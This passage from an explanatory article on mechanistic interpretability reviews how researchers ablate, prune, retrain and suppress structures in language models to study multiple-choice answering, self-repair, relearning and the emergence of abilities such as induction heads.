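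Under 1% of the components therefore account for most of the choice of letter at the end of the network. But earlier layers have already done much of the processing by then, and the replacement outputs include its results. The 80% is also a share of only the positive contributions to a score, so it does not mean that these components produce 80% of the model's exam performance.

The team looked at where each head gets its information to find out what it does. An attention head compares a list of numbers at the current token, called the query, with a list at each earlier token, called the key. It copies the most information from the tokens whose keys match the query best. Some of the 32 heads drew about equally on all four option letters. Others drew mostly on one letter, whatever the correct answer was, and a further group probably amplified information that had already reached the final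 token. Another group, the correct letter heads, drew on the letter of the right option and raised its score.

Lieberum and colleagues propose the following sequence, parts of which they have not confirmed:

1. Heads they call content gatherers copy information from the text of the right option to the final token.
2. The correct letter heads turn this information into a query that matches the label of that option.
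3. They copy the label's identity to the final token, which raises the score of that letter.

The most prominent content gatherer, head 18 in layer 24, had a much larger total effect than direct effect because it works mainly through the correct letter heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had total effects much smaller than their direct ones. The team had no satisfying explanation for this, but suspected that later layers might reduce scores that are too high.

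They could also reduce the correct letter heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary MMLU questions. This suggested that the heads rely on something simple, such as an option's place in the list, in which case the labels should not matter much. Changing the punctuation between options or deleting the introductory sentence made little difference. But when the labels were random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly even when intact, and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute at all. The heads appear to combine a fairly general signal for position with something specific to the letters A to D.

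### Smaller models and later ones

Lieberum and colleagues also tested two smaller Chinchilla models on MMLU, scoring them first by the answer's letter and then by its text.

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to chance when it answered with letters but clearly above chance when it answered with text, so it had some knowledge that it could not express as a letter. A second test required no knowledge. The model saw a word fragment and four lettered options, and had to give the letter of the option that matched the fragment. Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones had a loss of 1.39, the same as guessing evenly among the four letters, so they had learned to answer with one of the letters but not how to find the right one.

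The missing skill can explain why the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% rather than 32%, but not the whole jump. Scores by text also doubled between the two larger models, and that improvement did not depend on choosing a letter.

The team suspected that the skill appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the task is hard for a neural network. The effect of practice with the test format and the results from later models support this. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All the models could always write the correct colour, so any mistake with lettered options must come from matching the colour to its letter. Many of the models made few or no such mistakes.

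To find where this matching happens, Wiegreffe and colleagues ran each question twice, with the right option in a different place each time. They copied the state at the final token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 switched the letter the model chose, while copying it at earlier layers did not. Layer 24 also had the largest effect on HellaSwag, although the model scored much lower on that test. The step that picks the letter therefore seems to be largely the same whatever the question is about.

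When the options had labels such as Q, Z, R and X, two of the three models examined closely sometimes favoured A, B, C or D in the middle layers and switched to the actual labels only near the end. This fits the finding that Chinchilla's letter heads are partly specific to the letters A to D. However, the evidence comes from the logit lens, which can make some tokens look more likely in the middle layers than they are.

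*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) gives evidence that models choose an option first and attach a letter to it later. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the right answer from the internal states of two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They then shuffled the letters without retraining the classifiers. At the end of the list of options, the classifiers could still identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. Just before the model's answer, they could identify the letter but not the position.

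A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also changed the states. At the line break after each option, they altered a single direction that marked the option as right or wrong. This moved the score of the newly marked letter toward its value in a run where that letter was correct, by 75% to 87% of the way in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 38% to 45% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The marks on individual options therefore influence the answer. Changing the directions that identified the overall winner had almost no effect at the end of the list, even though the classifier could read the winner there. It had a large effect at the last token before the answer.

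### Two heads and two formats

Wong and colleagues leave open whether interventions on attention heads could separate choosing an option from finding its letter. One way to try is to look for a dissociation, a method that psychologists developed to study people with brain injuries. Suppose that a model answers the same questions in the letter format and in the cloze format, where the prompt lists no options, and that researchers switch off one head at a time:

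| Head switched off | Letter format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% |
| Head 1 | 30% | 74% |
| Head 2 | 78% | 35% |

Testing only head 1 gives a single dissociation, in which the damage affects one format and spares the other. Head 1 may be involved only in answering with letters, or the letter format may be more fragile, so that almost any damage would lower that score first. Testing head 2 as well gives a double dissociation, because removing it harms the cloze score and leaves the letter score nearly intact, which makes the fragility explanation unlikely.

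The survey by Barez and colleagues gives formulas that put numbers on such results:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part / normal performance)

specificity = effect on the target task / sum of the effects on all the tasks tested

For head 1 and the letter format, necessity is 1 − 30/80, or 63%. But on a four-option exam, a model that had lost the ability completely would still get 25% by guessing, so its necessity would be only 69%. Subtracting the chance level first gives a clearer measure. Head 1 then accounts for 50 of the 55 points above chance, or 91%. Its specificity is 50/51, or 98%, but this would probably fall if the researchers tested more tasks. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing the results with those for random sets of components of the same size.

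Even a double dissociation doesn't show that either head is dedicated to one format. In the games console that Jonas and Kording studied, two transistors would form a double dissociation if disabling each one stopped a different game, although neither was specialised for a game.

The table also would not separate test-taking from knowledge, because both formats require the model to know the answer. Removing a head that retrieves facts should lower both scores. A better comparison would pair the lettered corn question, which requires finding a letter but not recalling a fact, with an ordinary factual question that has no options. Lieberum and colleagues studied the correct letter heads only on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the model could still state facts normally without those heads.

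### When later parts make up for a removal

Self-repair, in which later parts of the network offset a removal, can make an important head look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined this in a Chinchilla-type model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual sentences. For most layers and sentences, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since the removal should also disrupt the layers after it.

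In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of the attention heads in layer 18 with outputs from other sentences. The attention heads in layer 20 then contributed much more to the right answer than before. The researchers named this response after the Hydra, the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off. They were surprised to find it in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts during training and so favors networks that develop backups. Several later feed-forward blocks also responded to the replacement, lowering the score of the leading answer less than they had before.

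Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved without the head.

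Some of this requires no response from any other head or neuron. The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number *S* that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number *S*′. The score then changes by

(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

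Suppose the right token's score is 15, including 0.5 from the head, and removing the head shrinks the stream by about 2%, so that *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21, even though no other component has compensated for the head's removal.

On the tokens where one head of a small Pythia model mattered most, resampling the head's output shrank the residual stream for 91% of tokens, replacing it with its average shrank the stream for 99%, and setting it to zero did so for 100%. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right token's score even though that head had been helping. Only normalisation could have caused this, because the head was in the last layer and no other component received its output.

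Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call this a rough indication. They measured it on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, and counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as the share of self-repair that normalisation explains, which is a different quantity.

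Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. If removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, the score falls by only 0.3. The measured self-repair is 0.7, although the neuron has not taken over the head's function. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final layer often made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect, but different neurons did this on different texts. In the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

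Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They also suggested that some later heads may do the same job as an earlier head, but only if it still needs doing.

### Removal as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the neurons working against the head are an example of a general pattern. On their account, some parts of the intact model oppose others all the time, and removing a part only reveals this opposition. The amount of apparent repair, on this view, depends on how far the replacement value is from the removed part's normal value.

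Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in one detail, such as the name of a city. In each model, the team found one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the verdict, which they call the core. They then defined the size of an intervention on a core neuron as

dose = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

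where *a* is the neuron's output on the current statement, *a*′ is its output on the partner statement, *m* is the midpoint between the two, and *v* is the replacement value. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner statement.

Suppose that a neuron's output, like that of the imaginary head described earlier, is 7 for the true statement and 5 for the false one:

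| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −6 | 6 |

Zeroing this neuron makes its signal six times stronger on both statements instead of removing it, and reverses it on the true one. Replacing the neuron's output with its average can also give an extreme dose if the two statements produce similar outputs. For example, if the outputs are 6.6 and 6.4 and the overall average is 6, the dose on the true statement is −5. With resampling, the dose depends on which text supplies the replacement.

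The team gave the core a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 later units, such as single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. For most of them the relationship was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Suppose a counterweight has an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −1.5. It contributes −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2.0 at a dose of −1. A researcher who used a dose of 0 would report 1.5 of self-repair, and one who used a dose of −1 would report 3.0, although both were studying the same unit.

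Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The team fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it on doses of 0.5 and −0.5, where the typical error was about 9% of the unit's full range. A backup that switches on only when the core fails should give a flat line followed by a rise, but this pattern did not appear. The sizes of the slopes also correlated with how closely the core's output matched each unit's input weights (rank correlation 0.73), which researchers can calculate without running the model.

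The team also tested GPT-2 Small on the task that first led researchers to describe backup heads. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom handed the key to" with "Anna". Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that a fixed opposition can look like self-repair, but weaker evidence that it explains all self-repair. The main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer. The team chose the 81 units because their weights linked them to words about truth or falsity, so the high share of counterweights may not be typical. Many smooth relationships look straight over a short range, and these responses levelled off beyond a full reversal. The match between weights predicts the size of a slope, but not whether the unit opposes or supports the core.

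Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results need not conflict, because replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text often shrinks the residual stream, while swapping one neuron's value between two nearly identical statements may hardly change the stream's size. The dose measure is hard to apply to ordinary text, which has no obvious partner text to define a dose of −1.

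### Two backups and two joint requirements

Switching off parts one at a time can mislead even if nothing compensates in these ways. Suppose two models each score 80% on a four-option exam, and two heads, A and B, are involved in each. In the first model either head is enough for the ability, while the second model needs both.

| Heads switched off | Score if A and B are backups | Score if both are required |
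|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| A | 80% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 25% |
| A and B | 25% | 25% |

In the first model, each head seems to account for none of the ability, yet removing both destroys it. In the second, each head seems to account for all 55 points above chance, so the two effects add up to 110 points, twice as many as the model can lose. Saying that head A is responsible for 100% of the ability would be true only in the sense that the ability fails without A, and it would be equally true of head B.

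Dividing the credit fairly does not reveal which case applies. One common method removes the heads in every possible order and averages the drop each one causes. For the backups, removing A costs nothing if A goes first and 55 points if it goes second. For the joint requirements, it costs 55 points if A goes first and nothing if it goes second. The average is 27.5 points for each head in both models. A simple calculation does separate them:

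interaction = drop from removing both − drop from removing A − drop from removing B

This gives +55 for the backups and −55 for the joint requirements. But it requires testing the heads together, and Chinchilla's 5,120 heads form about 13 million pairs, so researchers have to choose which pairs to test. An ability with three backups would also survive the removal of any pair.

The steps that Lieberum and colleagues propose are probably needed together. The correct letter heads need information from the content gatherers, and that information is of little use unless a later head turns it into a letter. Real cases are less clear-cut because each group has several members, and some may compensate when others are removed.

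If researchers prune a model that has several backups for an ability, its score can hold steady until they delete the last one and then collapse. A score can also change suddenly as models grow if the ability needs two parts that develop at different model sizes, because the score stays at chance until the second part works. Suppose one part works from 5 billion parameters and the other only from 50 billion. Removing either from a large model would destroy the ability, so the result would not show which part the smaller models lacked.

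### Emergence as a simpler mechanism

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, but nobody would call the result emergent. They reserve the term for cases where a system's parts organise in a way that allows a new and simpler description. For example, engineers can use a few quantities, such as pressure, to predict how water flows without tracking each molecule.

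For a language model, they require at least a small set of internal variables that explain or predict the behaviour and "screen off" the details beneath them. This means that once researchers know these variables, knowing the individual weights and activations would not improve their predictions. The requirement matters more for language models than for water because training adjusts each weight separately to fit a huge and complex body of text, so a model could in principle do well through a vast collection of special cases, with no simpler mechanism inside.

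This standard differs from the usual definition of emergence, which concerns whether anyone could have predicted an ability from smaller models. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will have a dangerous ability needs a forecast, whether or not the mechanism turns out to be simple. But researchers can use the standard to decide what to look for inside a model. Berti and colleagues turn it into three tests: whether a simple internal circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights. They add that most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested this way.

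Choosing a letter is one of the better candidates. An option's place in the list is a simple variable, and the correct-letter heads seem to use something like it. Replacing the outputs of the 45 components changes the letter, so the circuit also does well on the second test. It does not fully pass the third, because predicting what the heads do with unusual labels requires details that the simple description leaves out. If only the option's place mattered, random labels would work about as well as A to D. The evidence also covers only the choice of letter, while an MMLU score depends on knowledge too.

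Ordinary ablation mainly helps with the second test. It can identify parts that matter, but those parts may not be simple, and removing them does not show which features of their output the rest of the network uses. To test whether a variable screens off the details, researchers need to make replacements that should have no effect if it does. For example, they could take two questions on different subjects whose right answer is the third option, and swap the outputs of the correct letter heads between them. If only the option's place matters, both answers should stay the same. Barez and colleagues describe a systematic version of this method, called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the proposed explanation.

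Even passing all three tests in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla would not show that a mechanism first appeared at that size. Researchers would have to look for the same heads in the 7-billion-parameter model. That model may have no correct letter heads, or it may have them but lack the content gatherers that supply the information those heads use.

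## Removing parts or data and then training

A finished model may need a head that played no part in how its ability first developed. Researchers who want to know where an ability came from therefore have to include training in the experiment. They can remove part of the network and train it again, or change the training itself and see whether the ability still develops.

### How quickly a lost ability returns

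Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained three small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task. They measured performance by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the names it finds.

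| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After two epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After eight epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its performance when the researchers removed the neurons most responsive to place names, but it regained nearly all of it after two epochs, or passes through the training data. Other neurons had begun to respond to place names. One neuron in layer 5 that had responded most strongly to "1970" and "Bronze" now responded most strongly to words such as "Palestinian" and "Maltese". The neurons most responsive to place names also tended to be in earlier layers than before. The last layer's share of them fell from 22% to 9%, while layer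 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. Part of that shift may be automatic, because the ranking is relative and the removed neurons were concentrated in the late layers, so other neurons had to take their place.

Removing random neurons from DistilGPT2 did far more damage than removing the chosen ones, which weakens the claim that the chosen neurons were special. Lo and colleagues point out that the randomly pruned model took longer to return to its original score. But it also had more of its score to regain, and it gained 0.11 in the first two epochs, while the model with the chosen neurons removed gained 0.07.

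The speed of the recovery is also less striking than it looks, because the models had needed only three epochs to learn the task in the first place. Some of the ability may have survived in the remaining weights, or the model may have learned the task afresh from its general knowledge of language. Psychologists face the same problem when they study forgetting, and deal with it by measuring savings:

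savings = 1 − (training needed to relearn / training needed to learn for the first time)

The savings depend on which network the pruned model is compared with. Giving a network with random weights the same retraining would show whether the task is so easy that any network can learn it in two epochs. But if that network failed, it might be because it had not been pretrained on English. A stricter control is a network with the same pretraining and the same damage that has never learned to label names. If it learned as fast as the pruned model relearned, the savings would be zero, and fast recovery would show only that the remaining neurons could support the task.

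### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran similar controls in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained small transformers on artificial strings of letters. One task was to count how often "a" occurred. They then fine-tuned the models to count "b" instead, sometimes using only strings with exactly one more "b" than "a". A model can answer correctly on these strings by counting "a" and adding one.

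After this fine-tuning, the models counted "a" badly, but they still had the ability. When Jain and colleagues removed just 5 to 15 neurons, accuracy on "a" rose again and accuracy on "b" fell. This worked when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, which makes small adjustments to the weights. The researchers call the removed neurons a wrapper, a small addition that changes how the model uses an ability it already has.

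The researchers chose the neurons by how much removing them helped the model count "a"s. Deleting a dozen neurons is unlikely to create a counting procedure, so the search probably uncovered an existing ability, though it could in principle have built one. Simple classifiers could also predict the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's internal states. So removing neurons can raise a score, and a model that fails a test may still contain most of what it needs to pass.

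Retraining led to the same conclusion. The fine-tuned models learned to count "a" perfectly again in about 3,000 steps, or in at most 1,000 if counting "b" had been common in their original training. A control model that had originally learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The fine-tuned models therefore needed about a third fewer steps in the first case and at least 78% fewer in the second.

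Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned some models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control model had never seen a story with a twist. When the retraining began, two of the fine-tuned models, which differed in learning rate, wrote twists in the same share of their stories as the control did.

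| Steps of retraining | Fine-tuned model 1 | Fine-tuned model 2 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models recovered faster than the control learned, which is good evidence that they had kept something specific to twists. But the percentages are rough. Nearly all the reported figures are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each measurement used about 16 stories. The gap after 30 steps may therefore be only two to four stories. The loss is stronger evidence, because the control never reached the level of the fine-tuned models.

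A failure to recover is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues removed 12, 13 or 14 of Llama3-8B's 32 layers and then fine-tuned each pruned model. With 12 layers removed (37.5%), fine-tuning partly restored the point in the network at which the right option takes the lead. With 13 (40.6%) or 14 removed, the right option still trailed on average after fine-tuning, though by less than before. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning cannot rebuild structure that heavy pruning has destroyed.

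The first result counts against their view that layer 17 is a bottleneck, because the model partly recovered without that layer, the twelfth they removed. The other two results show only that the remaining layers did not relearn the task in three epochs of training. To show that 19 layers are too few, researchers would have to train a 19-layer model from scratch and find that it also failed.

### Is a pruned model like a small one?

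The idea that a large network contains a capable small one is older than the dispute over emergence. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained image classifiers, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained these sparse networks again. Some matched the full network's accuracy with a fifth of its weights or fewer, but did worse when started from new random values. Frankle and Carbin called the successful sparse networks winning tickets, because a large network contains many possible sub-networks and so is more likely to include one with lucky starting values.

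Lucky starting values are not always necessary. Lo and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Liu and others in which randomly pruned networks, trained from scratch, matched the accuracy of full ones, particularly when the networks were large. Both experiments suggest that a task can require far fewer weights than the full network has, but they don't show that deleting weights from a trained model produces the same model as training at the smaller size from the start.

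The number of remaining parameters doesn't determine what a pruned language model can do. When Su and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 67% on MMLU with one choice of layers and about the level of guessing with another. The amount of storage a model takes up doesn't consistently predict its score either. When Ma and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, the 14-billion-parameter model at 2 bits scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, but the 32-billion-parameter model at 2 bits scored lower than the 14-billion-parameter model at 8 bits.

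In the 2023 experiments by Jin and others, fact recall declined first both in pruned models and in smaller ones trained from scratch, but the same order of decline can have different causes. For a closer comparison, researchers could train two models of the smaller size with different seeds and count how often they get the same questions right. If the pruned model agreed with either of them about as often as they agreed with each other, it could fairly be called similar to a small model.

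### Why larger models keep rare tasks

A more basic reason to expect a difference is that small models may fail to learn some tasks that they have enough capacity to perform, as Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They motivate their experiments with the standard formula for loss, in which one term shrinks with more parameters and another with more data. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes but the first remains, so a small model would never catch up with a sufficiently large one. They acknowledge that the formula may not hold that far. A gap in loss could also come from slightly worse predictions everywhere instead of a few missing tasks.

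To find out what the small model misses, they studied simple networks learning a mixture of 32 tasks. Each task depends on several features, and the network has room for a limited number. Training favours the features with the highest utility:

utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature contributes to it

Suppose that task A makes up 92% of the data and task B 8%, and that each has features that contribute 1, 0.25, 0.11 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, A's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, while B's have 0.08 and 0.02. A network with room for three features learns only A's. With room for four, it also learns B's main feature. If B had been the only task, a network with room for one feature could have learned that feature.

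Gu and colleagues found a similar competition for storage with their invented biographies. Huang and colleagues explain how the small network fails to retain the rare task. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples at once, keeping the total number the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch, but training on the common tasks erased it before the next batch arrived. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks well, so the updates from those tasks were weak and learning on the rare task could accumulate.

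The team then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks. One task was to learn a hidden order among 100 arbitrary tokens and compare any two of them, and the other was a form of addition. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs were kept for testing, so memorising the examples was not enough. When the tasks were rare in the training data, only the larger models learned them. Spacing the comparison examples further apart also made learning worse, even though the total number stayed the same. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction in which the weights had to move for the comparison task, but there was almost no overlap in the billion-parameter model.

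These tasks are very simple, so the account may not explain the jump on MMLU. But if it is right for some abilities, size matters more for learning them than for performing them. A large model could then learn a rare task and still perform it after careful pruning removed most of its weights, while a model trained at the smaller size would never learn it. Researchers could test this by pruning the 4-billion-parameter OLMo to the size of a model that failed.

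The same account could explain why pruned models and small models sometimes fail in the same order. Many pruning methods are designed to preserve performance on ordinary text, so they are likely to remove whatever contributes least to it, which is also what a small model never learns. But pruning removes parts of a solution that a large network found, whereas a small network has to find its own. The size at which a pruned model loses an ability is therefore not an estimate of the size at which that ability would first appear as models are scaled up.

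### Suppressing a structure while a model learns

The most direct way to test whether an ability grew out of a structure is to stop the structure from forming. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) explains why removing the structure from the finished model is not enough. A structure may develop early and stop being useful, like the human tailbone, but remain so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage.

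"Sudden Drops in the Loss" studies BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. During normal training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly started to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model's scores on a grammar test began to rise. In each question of the test, the model has to give the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

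To control the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages for three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Usual loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
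| Attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Attention penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop. Suppressing it removed 7 of the 24 points above chance, so most of what the test measures developed in another way, and the team acknowledges that the model eventually develops alternatives for some of it. Rewarding the structure didn't improve the grammar score either. The penalty may also do harm itself, because it stops the model from attending to some of the most informative words in the sentence. Penalizing attention between unrelated words at the same distance would help to separate this harm from the effect of losing the structure.

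No experiment on a finished model could have revealed the effect of timing. When the researchers lifted the penalty early, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. When they lifted it late, the abrupt rise never happened. The worst results came from lifting it at around 6,000 steps, while the model was switching to a different strategy.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

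The best-studied case is induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Durs" was followed by "leys" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "leys" more likely the next time "Durs" appears. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form abruptly early in training, at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the models become much better at using earlier text, which the researchers measured as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. This drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4.

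Two changes at the same time could have a common cause, so the team altered the architecture. An induction head has to find the token that came after an earlier "Durs", which means that each token must carry information about the one before it. In an ordinary transformer, a head in an earlier layer supplies that information, and a one-layer model therefore cannot form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues mixed it in directly:

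new key = *s* × key of this token + (1 − *s*) × key of the previous token

The key is the list that a head compares with its query, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement they had lacked, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is much better evidence than the coincidence in time, but Olsson and colleagues still rate it as weak for large models, where other mechanisms may contribute.

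Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did the reverse and suppressed copying. They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way, but left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. Only one attention head scored above 80% on a test for induction heads at any point in training, compared with 12 in a normally trained model, though the scores of those 12 peaked early and then fell. The team also trained a control model, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the normal model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, the control with 93.5%, and the model with suppressed copying with 13.3%, which shows that the choice of tokens mattered.

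The model could still learn from examples when it couldn't copy the answer from them. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, a model has to supply "Cairo". Across 34 such tasks, the model with suppressed copying averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, they scored 22.1% and 15.1% respectively.

The last comparison probably makes the altered model look better than it is. Its training left out the tokens that copying would predict correctly but kept those that copying would get wrong, which discouraged repetition. A model that avoids repetition has an advantage when the right answer is never in the prompt. The scores are also low, and the main results come from one seed. Even so, the similar scores in the ordinary test are strong evidence that a model can develop this ability without many induction heads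 forming suddenly.

When Şahin and colleagues measured the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens only where copying could not help, the normal model no longer showed a sudden rise. Olsson and colleagues had therefore found a real, abrupt change in copying, but their measure was a poor guide to other ways of learning from context.

Adding more of a structure doesn't necessarily help either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. The models' induction heads became more active, but the models' average score on 14 standard tests hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with the added sequences scored 24.3%, and the model trained without them scored 24.2%. These scores are so low that the tests may have been too hard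 to show a benefit.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This hurt learning from examples more than removing random heads did, and the normally trained models had the largest relative drop. Extra practice had given the other models more induction activity but made them less dependent on any particular heads, so a prominent structure is not necessarily essential.

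A network may not need the usual structure if it has another way to do the same job. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component. These models copied better than ordinary models on random sequences, but in a test with 128 tokens they had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Suppressing a structure can show that training usually relies on it, but another design or training signal may produce the same ability.

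### Removing data

Researchers can also remove part of the training text instead of part of the network. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) continued training Llama 2, a mostly English model, on Basque text. Developers usually include some English in this kind of training, and the team compared a mix containing 20% English tokens with one containing none. They tested the models on Basque multiple-choice exams, where guessing gets about 26% of answers right, and on a pattern test with no language in it. For example, a prompt might contain several lists of numbers, each followed by its largest member, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new list.

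| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Perplexity on Basque | Basque exams | Pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 13.66 | 29.5% | 49.2% |
| Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| English in the first 10% of steps only | 2.65 | 42.4% | 46.3% |
| Basque only, with averaged weights | 2.71 | 41.4% | 43.0% |

The models trained with and without English predicted Basque equally well, but their exam scores differed by 7 points. Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal, but this rule does not always hold when the training data differ. Exam prompts are rare in ordinary Basque text, so loss on that text is a poor measure of how well a model handles them. When Elhady and colleagues measured how well a 7-billion-parameter version predicted the answer letters, the damage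 from removing English appeared almost immediately.

That version's score on the pattern test fell nearly to zero in the first few steps without English. The gap in exam scores became clear only after about 3,000 of the 10,000 steps. A researcher who looked only at exam scores would have dated the cause thousands of steps too late.

The last row of the table is the most informative, because it shows that English text was not the only way to get the exam ability. Without English, the weights moved further in the first ten steps than they did in the whole of training with it. To limit this movement, the team replaced the weights after each step with an average:

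new weights = 0.92 × previous weights + 0.08 × freshly updated weights

Averaging restored most of the lost exam score without any English text. English therefore seems to have protected an ability the model already had while the model adapted to Basque. Without the averaging experiment, readers could easily have concluded that the model learned to answer Basque exams from English text.

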